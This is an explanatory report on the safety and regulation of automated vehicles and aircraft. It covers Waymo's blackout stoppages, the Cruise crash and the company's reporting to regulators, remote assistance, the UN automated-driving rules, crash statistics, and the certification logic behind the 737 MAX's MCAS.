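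Waymo (2026) later told the state regulator that the first signals went dark around noon and that requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m. It suspended its taxi service at 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. In more than 96% of all the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to move it.

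According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes during the blackout, and others blocked fire crews and buses. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The blackout had therefore also overwhelmed the people who were supposed to help clear the cars. Most reports of blocked streets came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers.

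Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. It argued that the regulator did not need to act further. The city wants every company to have an emergency plan that grows with its fleet, and to test that plan with local agencies. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. A system that handles each car's request separately may not find that order.

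Later stoppages support the case for broader planning. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reports that more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan on the night of 31 March 2026, and that some passengers spent up to 90 minutes inside. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymos ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday. Better handling of dark traffic lights would not have helped, and remote advisers cannot move a car with an empty battery.

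### The Cruise crash

The most serious failure of a driverless taxi after a collision took less than nine seconds. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by its law firm, Quinn Emanuel, with a reconstruction by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

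| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.8 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at about 19 mph |
| 0.2 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.8 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves off with her underneath |
| 5.8 | It detects a mismatch in the rotation of its wheels and begins an immediate stop |
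| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on. The car moved off because of two errors. Its sensors had lost track of her position, so the software recorded a side impact, which required the car to pull over, instead of a frontal impact, which required an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it should have stopped, but a map error made the software treat the spot as unsuitable.

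Pulling over is normally sensible, but after hitting a person the car should stay where it is until someone has checked underneath.

Remote staff could hardly have prevented the dragging. The car set off again 1.8 seconds after the impact, which left an agent barely enough time to see the images. According to a Cruise employee's notes, one agent in Arizona later recalled seeing and hearing bumps, and another recalled that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them. Remote staff could have helped if the car had been designed to stay still after any impact with a person until they gave it permission to move.

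### What Cruise told regulators

By the next morning, Cruise's leaders knew that the car had dragged the woman. More than 100 employees had heard about it before the company met officials that day. But its press team kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her.

Cruise staff did not mention the dragging aloud in their meetings with regulators, but they played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed it. Quinn Emanuel found that poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video clearly and fully. Cruise sent NHTSA a copy the same day. But it left the dragging out of the written reports due one day and ten days after the crash, and disclosed it only in the 30-day report. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, saying the company had not told it about the pullover.

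Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and said the evidence did not establish intent to mislead them. The firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. Smith (2024) also noted that the firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). The charge contradicts the law firm's finding on intent. In November 2024 the company agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and meet certain conditions for three years, and prosecutors can revive the case if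 it breaks the agreement. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024).

### What companies disclose about remote staff

The replies to Markey in 2026, along with later answers to his office, allow a rough comparison.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way network delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not disclosed |
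| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 0.10–0.14 s, at worst 0.5 s |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 0.3 s to the agent, 0.08 s back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 0.2 s |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No, but see below | 0.15 s in the US, 0.25 s abroad |
| Zoox | United States | No | At worst 0.33 s |

Tesla describes direct control as a last resort for moving a badly placed car, and staff can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained American staff prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo said in February that nobody had used the tool outside training.

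Waymo grew from six American cities in February to 15 by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports that the company temporarily restricted freeway driving in November. The February staffing figures may therefore be out of date.

Markey objected that about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where they have longer network delays and need only a Philippine driving licence. Waymo replied that it trains them in American road rules and leaves collisions and other complex events to staff in the United States. It also said that the outside auditor TÜV SÜD had checked its remote assistance programme. The extra delay makes little difference to an exchange that takes several seconds. The objection about licences is stronger, because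 an agent who misjudges a local rule can give advice that the car cannot correct.

His strongest complaint is that none of the seven companies would say how often their vehicles need help. Waymo said the raw number was immaterial because its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, and that competitors could exploit the data. But without knowing how often requests come in and how long each one takes, outsiders cannot judge whether 70 agents are enough. A regulator could collect these figures confidentially and ask how the company would handle a sudden surge in requests.

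### Legal duties of remote staff

Senator Edward J. Markey found no US federal standards for remote assistance. His office announced plans for a bill that would regulate where remote staff work, their qualifications and network delay, and require companies to report on their operations.

The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on approving fully automated vehicles, is more specific about what remote staff may do. In the original 2022 text, a "remote intervention operator" may confirm a manoeuvre that the automated driving system (ADS) proposes while the vehicle is standing still, or tell the ADS to begin a minimum risk manoeuvre. The operator may not drive the vehicle, and the ADS must continue to perform the driving task. Passengers must be able to call the operator from inside the vehicle.

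UN Regulation 157 sets no duties for remote staff because it relies on a fallback user in the driver's seat. Since 2022, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a UN treaty, has allowed an ADS to replace the driver if it complies with national technical rules and national laws on operating such vehicles. The treaty lets each country decide what training remote staff need and how many vehicles one person may look after.

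## Getting an automated car approved

The Vienna Convention allows an ADS to drive only if it complies with national technical rules, and countries enforce such rules in two ways. In Europe and Japan, an authority must approve a type of car before the manufacturer may sell it. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies its own cars, and the government can act afterwards if it finds a defect.

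### Approval before sale or recall afterwards

To get type approval, a manufacturer submits documents and sample vehicles to an authority. If the authority is satisfied, it approves every car built to that design. Under a 1958 UN treaty, countries that apply a UN regulation accept each other's approvals under it. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists the EU, Japan and South Korea among the participants, so an approval from Germany can be valid in Japan.

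An American manufacturer declares that its cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective, as the law firm Sidley Austin explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*. None of them covers automated driving. A company can therefore put a driverless car on the road without federal approval of how the car drives, if it meets the standards for brakes, lights and so on, and the state allows it. If the car proves dangerous, NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall.

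Type approval can stop a bad design before it hurts anyone, but the authority has to judge a system that has hardly been used in ordinary traffic. Self-certification produces evidence from real roads sooner, but some of it comes from crashes. Tesla had sold about two million of the affected cars by the time of the Autopilot recall in 2023.

### The votes of June 2026

In June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, voted on two sets of rules for automated driving at Level 3 and above. The two sets have largely the same technical requirements but different legal effects.

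Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, China and Canada. According to the minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, 12 members voted on 24 June to establish it, including the EU, the United States, China and Japan, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The regulation does not bind anyone directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of it at home, and that a member that finds it cannot do so is expected to give a written reason.

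Draft UN Regulation 185 is the version for countries with type approval. It will take longer to enter into force than the month or so that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported for the new rules. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July. The draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, and it would enter into force on the day of its adoption. A country will not be bound at that point if it has objected or given notice that it will not apply the regulation from that day. In early December 2026, members still had almost two months to object. A blocking minority looks unlikely, since the EU, Japan and Britain all supported the rules.

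### What the manufacturer has to show

Both texts require a safety management system, the organisation and procedures a company uses to find and control risks. The system must cover development, production and the years after sale, and be independently audited at regular intervals. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager at the time of the Tempe crash, and such an audit would have exposed that gap without anyone testing the car.

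The manufacturer must also present a safety case, a structured argument that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk. The argument consists of claims, each backed by reasons and evidence. A simplified safety case for a Level 3 car approaching the end of its permitted motorway might include these three claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What an assessor might ask |
|---|---|---|
| The car knows where the permitted section ends | Map checks and test drives | How soon does the map show new road works? |
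| The fallback user has time to respond | Takeover times from simulators and roads | Do the results include the slowest drivers, or only averages? |
| The car stops safely if nobody responds | Simulations and track tests | What if a fault has disabled the sensors that check the next lane? |

The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. A simulator can run a million dangerous cut-ins, but the accuracy of its results depends on its models of sensors, tyres and other drivers. A track test uses the real car and can check some of those models, but engineers can stage only a limited number of scenes. Driving on public roads exposes the car to situations nobody thought to simulate, though rarely the most dangerous ones. GlobalAutoRegs records a late amendment that requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. The authority can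 also demand tests of its own.

After the sale, the manufacturer has to monitor its cars, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities. The cars must store data about safety-related events. This part of the scheme relies on manufacturers to report candidly, but Cruise, for example, left the most important fact out of its written reports to NHTSA.

An automated feature must aim to stop in a safe place whether or not it relies on a fallback user, as SAE International pointed out in an April proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). But manufacturers' reports may miss cars that stop in dangerous places. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the experts drafting the official guidance removed provisions on choosing a stopping place from its text on failures to reach a safe state in July. They put off dealing with collisions that a badly chosen place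 contributed to until the next phase of their work.

### The competent and careful driver

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* quotes the central requirement that an ADS perform "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver".

This is a higher standard than the average driver meets, because average crash rates include crashes by people who are drunk, tired or using a phone. Suppose that such lapses cause a quarter of all crashes. A car that only matched the average would then crash a third more often than drivers would without those lapses.

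The standard has no fixed measurement, so manufacturers can choose how to show that a car meets it. They can compare the car with a reference driver, such as the attentive driver modelled in UN Regulation 157, or show that it behaves as good drivers do, for instance in the gaps it leaves. Under wording proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, no single approach is considered better, and manufacturers should explain their choice. A company could therefore choose the comparison that makes its car look best. A reference driver is also only as realistic as the data behind it, and researchers have few detailed records of how careful people act in the last second before a crash.

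An overall comparison can also hide particular failures. A fleet could crash less often than careful drivers and still make mistakes that no careful driver would make, such as driving on after hitting a pedestrian, as the Cruise car did.

### Checking that the fallback user is ready

The UN rules distinguish between automated features that need a fallback user and those that do not. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that when a feature needs a fallback user, the system must verify that this person is ready before handing over control. If nobody suitable responds, the car has to bring itself to a safe state.

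The rules call a ready person "suitably engaged". One sign is that the person is looking at the area relevant to the driving task, according to a summary of the draft on GlobalAutoRegs. Regulation 157 includes a similar check, but the new rules rely much less on fixed times. Sidley notes that the January draft of the global regulation set no quantitative performance requirements, so a manufacturer would have to justify its time budget in the safety case.

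Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, proposed stricter wording in autumn 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists their main changes:

- The person would have to be physically in position to use the controls, a test that would replace contact with the steering wheel.
- The car could count looks at several relevant areas, instead of a single one.
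- The person would have to show an appropriate response to the handover.
- Warnings would grow stronger if the person did not re-engage in time.
- The car would give up control gradually, and could take it back if the person was not driving safely.
- If time ran out, the car would have to stop by itself instead of handing over.

The proposal on gaze would help a driver who sensibly checks the mirrors. Requiring an appropriate response would matter more, because it comes closer to testing whether the driver understands the scene. But it would be hard to apply, because on a clear, straight road the right response may be to do almost nothing, and a camera cannot distinguish a driver who does so deliberately from one who has not yet understood the situation.

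The group also proposes specifying that early notice of a handover does not start the handover procedure. This would suit staged warnings, since a car could prepare the driver before the time allowed for the handover starts to run.

The text that governments voted on includes none of these changes. The group that will consider them was due to first meet on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* had made a related complaint about driver assistance, where the main safeguard is that drivers stay "visually engaged". The FIA, the international motoring federation, took a similar line in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), which welcomed the rules but warned that a car's technical ability to drive does not ensure that an ordinary owner will know how to use it safely.

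### Why road testing alone cannot prove safety

A manufacturer might hope to skip these arguments by driving a test fleet until its record speaks for itself. For deaths, this takes far too long. If a fleet has a rate of r deaths per mile and the deaths are independent of one another, the probability of driving m miles without any is e^(−rm). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, the fleet has to drive so far that a fleet with rate r would have had only a 5% chance of avoiding a death:

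e^(−rm) = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3 ÷ r

In 2016 the American research organisation RAND applied the formula to the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated a required distance of about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

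Even then, the manufacturer would have shown only that its cars are probably no deadlier than average. To measure their death rate to within 20%, it would need to observe about 96 deaths, because the relative uncertainty of a count is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the count. At the death rate for human driving, that would take 8.8 billion miles.

Less severe crashes are more common, so studying them yields an answer sooner. The bottom three rows of the table use Waymo's calculations of human drivers' crash rates on the streets where it operates.

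| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without a single case |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

A fleet can therefore produce good evidence about injuries long before it produces any about deaths. But a car that avoids many minor collisions may not avoid fatal ones to the same extent, since these often involve higher speeds and different mistakes.

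The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. Manufacturers update their software often, and a new version may fix one fault and introduce another. Strictly, the miles that earlier versions drove are evidence only about those versions. The same applies when a fleet moves to a city with snow or starts using motorways. Most of the earlier miles are still relevant if little has changed, but someone has to justify that in a safety case.

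### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost the distance in RAND's example, and at RAND's rate there would be about three deaths over that many miles. This mileage does not settle the question about deaths, because Waymo's main results combine deaths with serious injuries, and RAND's rate covers all American roads, while Waymo drives mostly in cities.

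Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes. The ranges are rough 95% confidence limits that treat the human figure as exact.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
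| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance alone cannot explain differences of this size. The remaining doubt is about the comparison with human drivers. Waymo's researchers built it from police records and traffic volumes in the same cities. They counted only passenger vehicles, left out freeways and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

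For injury crashes, Waymo also allowed for the 32% that NHTSA estimates are never reported to the police. Without that correction, human drivers would have had about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would fall only from 82% to 74%. Waymo didn't correct the other two outcomes for unreported crashes, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in those rows.

The adjustment for location is harder for outsiders to judge. It puts the rate for human drivers at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix, so Waymo's reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. A flaw in the adjustment could change these figures considerably, but only a very large one could eliminate the benefit.

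The figure for serious injuries is the least certain because it is based on three crashes. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Three more cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

Waymo's record is much stronger evidence than Tesla's crash rates for its driver assistance, which compare motorway miles with other miles. But the human drivers in Waymo's comparison include drunk and distracted people, many of them in older cars without emergency braking. The results therefore show that Waymo's service is safer than average driving on these streets, but not directly that it meets the UN standard of a competent and careful driver. The reduction of about 80% in injury crashes is large enough that it may well do so.

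The benefit also varies with the type of crash. Injury crashes at junctions were 96% below the human figure, but rear-end crashes were only 48% below it and made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The published counts do not separate out those in which the Waymo was in front.

Waymo's staff did the analysis, but they used crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA and published the list of reports, so others can repeat it. The chief research officer of the insurers' institute IIHS praised Waymo's openness. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who criticised Waymo's preparation for emergencies, has long argued that low injury rates cannot establish that driverless cars cause fewer deaths. The calculation above supports his argument. The results apply only to Waymo, because other companies' cars have different sensors and software and would need their own records.

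### Fixed tests or safety cases

Regulators could instead require every car to pass a list of tests. The cut-in formula in Regulation 157 works this way, because the car either avoids the collision or fails. Such a test gives the same result whoever runs it, and a manufacturer cannot use argument to get a failing car approved. A simple test might have prevented the Tempe crash, since pushing a dummy across a test track away from any crosswalk would probably have revealed the flaw in Uber's software.

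A list of tests covers only the situations its writers thought of, and manufacturers can tune their cars to pass it. Few people would have thought of a test that reproduced the Cruise crash. A good safety case should catch the general problem by describing what the car does after any impact it does not correctly identify.

Japan's representative told the World Forum in March that the new UN rules depend less on strict tests with pass marks than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, welcomed this approach in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) because the rules do not favour any particular technology. Its members have an interest in that flexibility because they hope to sell many kinds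 of sensor and software, but it also spares regulators from rewriting the rules for each new design.

Critics of safety cases point out that the manufacturer writes the argument and knows far more about the system than the assessor does. A reasonable-looking assumption can also be wrong, like the one about pilots' reactions in the safety case for the Air France A330.

Newer software is harder to assess. Some companies now use a single AI model for everything from recognising objects to choosing a path. Japan warned the UN experts in October that such a model gives little insight into its decisions, and that investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause. A manufacturer can still present test results for such a system, but it can say less about why they should hold in situations it has not tested.

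The result of an assessment also depends heavily on which authority does it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that when Switzerland asked about the requirement that authorities be competent, Britain explained that it applies only to the authority granting approval. Other countries then have to trust that authority's judgement. Britain has also found requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching instructions for assessing them. Detailed guidance is meant to make assessments more consistent, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that governments will not vote on it before March 2027.

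The two methods work best together. Fixed tests can set a minimum standard for well-known dangers, and the safety case can cover the rest. China seems to be moving toward this combination, since its representative told the UN working party in January that its national rules would add more detailed provisions to the global text, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### American, European and British rules in late 2026

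The United States voted for the global regulation, but Sidley thinks it will almost certainly not copy the text into federal law. A safety case does not fit easily into a system whose standards have to be objective. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. In July 2026 it asked for comments by July 2027 on possible chapters about safety cases, safety management, remote assistance and other subjects.

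According to its *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA has also studied how 81 existing standards apply to unconventional designs, such as cars without a steering wheel or pedals. Many of these standards assume a human driver. NHTSA has also asked to renew its crash-reporting rules for three years with lighter requirements. Waymo's comparison relies on those reports, so collecting less detail could make such studies harder to repeat.

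Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. It would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the states' differing rules with a federal framework. Until Congress passes such a law, states keep powers like the one California used to suspend Cruise's permit.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, but manufacturers could get approval only for small production runs. The Commission amended these rules in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). Europalov, a Norwegian guide to EU law, reproduces the reasoning for lifting the limit first for cars that park themselves in a car park. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation 185 to its approval system, and Japan and South Korea to follow.

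Under a 2018 law, the British government still keeps a list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves without a person monitoring them. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026, explains that a Level 3 car approved under Regulation 157 should normally qualify for the list. The agency first checks for evidence that the car can follow British traffic rules and that the manufacturer has validated the system on British roads.

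The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for a fuller scheme, in which the government authorises each type of vehicle and holds a named company responsible for how it drives. The Act requires safety principles that hold these vehicles to at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers, a standard much like the one in the UN rules. In 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

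## Getting an automated aircraft function certified

Britain and the UN judge an automated car against a careful and competent human driver. Regulators of large aircraft instead limit how often each kind of failure may occur. For a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft, the limit is about once in a billion flight hours. Whether a failure is that serious often depends on what the pilots do in the next few seconds. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed how little evidence the industry had about how pilots would respond.

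### Severity classes and their limits

The manufacturer starts by listing what each system does and asking what would happen if it stopped working or did the wrong thing. Engineers then put each failure condition in one of five classes. The limits in the table below come from the FAA's safety assessment guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), and the last column gives the usual software level.

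| Class | Typical effect | Most often it may happen, per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B |
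| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the last figure comes from the aim of having less than one accident caused by system failures in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one accident in a billion flight hours. The 100 is a round number, not a count for any particular aircraft.

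If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, they fly 75 million hours in all. Over that time, a single failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 7% chance of causing an accident. If all 100 failure conditions were at the limit, they would cause seven or eight accidents. The FAA treats the limits as guidelines, and a calculation that meets them is not enough for approval.

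### Why one failure must never be enough

Under a separate rule, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however rare the manufacturer calculates that failure to be. The FAA allows exceptions only in extreme cases, such as when a failure is physically implausible. Nobody can test a part for a billion hours, so a claim that it fails only once in that time would rest mostly on theory.

Backups make the target reachable. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But failures are often not independent, as when ice affected more than one of the speed probes on Air France 447 at about the same time. Engineers therefore also have to search for causes that could disable several parts together.

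A backup may also have failed weeks earlier without anyone noticing. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) is a rule that tightens the limits on such hidden failures and has been in force since September 2024. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the backup has already failed, the main part must not fail more than about once in a million hours.

### Software levels

This arithmetic does not work for software, because software doesn't wear out. A programming mistake produces the same wrong output in every aircraft that meets the same conditions. The FAA accepts that engineers cannot test every possible state of a complex system, and asks instead for a disciplined development process, called development assurance. The process is stricter when a malfunction would have more severe consequences.

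Most manufacturers follow an industry standard called DO-178C for software. Engineers write down what the software must do, trace each part of the code to one of those requirements, and test it. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also make every decision in the code evaluate to both true and false. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome.

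These checks catch code that departs from its requirements, but they are much weaker when the requirement itself is wrong, as it was on the 737 MAX.

### Rules on cockpit design and crew error

American rules also require a cockpit that helps pilots avoid mistakes. Under a section that the FAA added in 2013, the controls and displays of equipment used by the crew must suit the crew's tasks, and the equipment must behave predictably enough for the crew to know when and how to intervene. The FAA's accompanying guidance, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), is meant to reduce errors caused by the design and help crews notice and manage those that still occur.

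A separate rule requires alerts to identify the problem and the action the crew should take, and to remain easy to understand when several go off together. Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, a warning should also come while the aircraft and the crew can still prevent a catastrophe.

The FAA is still updating its guidance on cockpit controls. According to AIN's *FAA Seeks Input on Updated Flightdeck Controls Draft Advisory Circular* (2026), it took comments until 24 September on a draft to replace the 2011 version. The draft covers controls including touchscreens and speech recognition.

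### How a pilot's response enters the calculation

Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours, and the aircraft will crash unless the pilot recovers. To keep crashes to one in a billion hours, the pilot may miss the recovery with a probability p of at most

p = (1 ÷ 1,000,000,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 100,000) = 1 ÷ 10,000

The manufacturer does not have to prove that figure. The FAA says that estimating the probability of crew errors is "not currently considered feasible". Instead, the manufacturer checks that the aircraft will give the crew the right indications, that the crew will recognise them, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. If the indications are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the manufacturer may assume in its analysis that the pilot's action succeeds.

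If the pilot is sure to recover from a failure, it only means extra work, and engineers may call it major instead of catastrophic. The permitted rate then rises 10,000-fold, from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and the ban on single failures no longer applies. Engineers who call such a failure major are therefore assuming that pilots fail to recover at most once in 10,000 times, although nobody has to write that number down.

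Estimates from other industries put the chance of error in confusing emergencies much higher. In their 1983 handbook for American nuclear plants, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann assume that control-room staff will almost certainly fail to diagnose an abnormal event within the first minute. The chance of failure falls to 1 in 10 after ten minutes, and reaches 1 in 10,000 only after an hour. HEART, a British method from the same decade, gives about a 55% chance of error for a completely unfamiliar task done in a hurry. These figures rely partly on expert judgement. A pilot who has drilled one response to one clear signal will do much better, but loses much of that advantage when a fault appears in an unfamiliar way.

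Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, reviewed the few published measurements of pilots' response times for the FAA.

| Situation in the simulator | Response |
|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance instruction after 40 seconds' notice of the other aircraft | Under 2 s on average |
| Collision-avoidance instruction in an early prototype | 1 to 7 s |
| Alert that requires immediate action | Allow 8 to 11 s |
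| Automation unexpectedly stops a descent | 7 of 16 pilots judged it correctly, after 18 s on average |

The allowance of 8 to 11 seconds comes from studies of one aircraft in the early 1980s. It includes two or three seconds to notice the alert, five or six to decide what to do, and one or two to start acting. The pilots in the last row came from a French aerospace school, and many had little experience with such automation. When the researchers added a cue showing that the pilot's input conflicted with the automation, every pilot responded correctly.

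Directly testing an assumption of one miss in 10,000 would be almost impossible. By the method RAND used for road testing, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 trials without a miss to be 95% confident in the assumption. Each trial would need a crew that did not expect the failure, so the manufacturer could hardly reuse the same pilots.

The FAA therefore has a reason not to put a number on crew error. Pilots also rescue aircraft from many faults that designers never foresaw, and giving them no credit would mean adding backups to systems that crews manage easily. But if the rate of crew error is too uncertain to estimate, treating it as zero is hard to justify when a failure leaves the crew only seconds to respond.

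### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX is an updated 737 with larger engines in redesigned housings. In some conditions, these tended to push the nose up when the wing was meeting the air at a steep angle. Boeing countered this with software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by turning the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

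Boeing first designed MCAS for fairly high speeds. In March 2016 it extended the system to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move farther to have the same effect. The limit on each movement rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

The aircraft had two sensors measuring the wing's angle to the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. The Associated Press (2019) reported that faulty readings from a single sensor activated MCAS before both crashes. The pilots could stop or reverse the nose-down movement with a switch on the control wheel. If the reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

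### Why Boeing classed the failure as major

Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS movement to its full limit in normal flight as a major hazard. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, from September 2019, describes the reasoning. Boeing expected pilots to notice the movement easily from the turning trim wheel beside them, the change in the flight path or the heavier controls, and to cancel the force immediately with the trim switches. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to follow a memorised procedure and turn off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches.

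FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models. The guidance specified "immediate action" but gave no number of seconds. One MCAS movement lasted 9 or 10 seconds, so a pilot who took the 8 to 11 seconds in the table above to begin responding would do so when the movement was nearly or completely finished.

Boeing checked its classification with pilots in a simulator. It made the stabiliser move as MCAS would have moved it, but did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause this movement. The test pilots therefore faced one clear problem, without the other alarms a bad sensor would set off. The table of contents of the House Transportation Committee's final report on the MAX lists, under the word "catastrophic", a ten-second test scenario involving one of Boeing's own test pilots.

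The failure was officially classified as only major, so the rule against relying on a single sensor did not apply. The aircraft already carried a second sensor, which would have been easy to use.

### The three flights

A sensor on the left side of a Lion Air MAX gave false readings on two flights in a row in October 2018. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX had a similar fault in March 2019. In each case the captain's control column began to shake, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes.

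| | Earlier Lion Air flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reading, compared with the other sensor | About 20° higher | About 20° higher | About 59° higher |
| First MCAS movement | 10 s | 10 s | 9 s |
| Did the crew use the cutout switches? | Yes, after several movements | No | Yes, but power to the motor later returned |
| Outcome | Landed | All 189 on board died | All 157 on board died |

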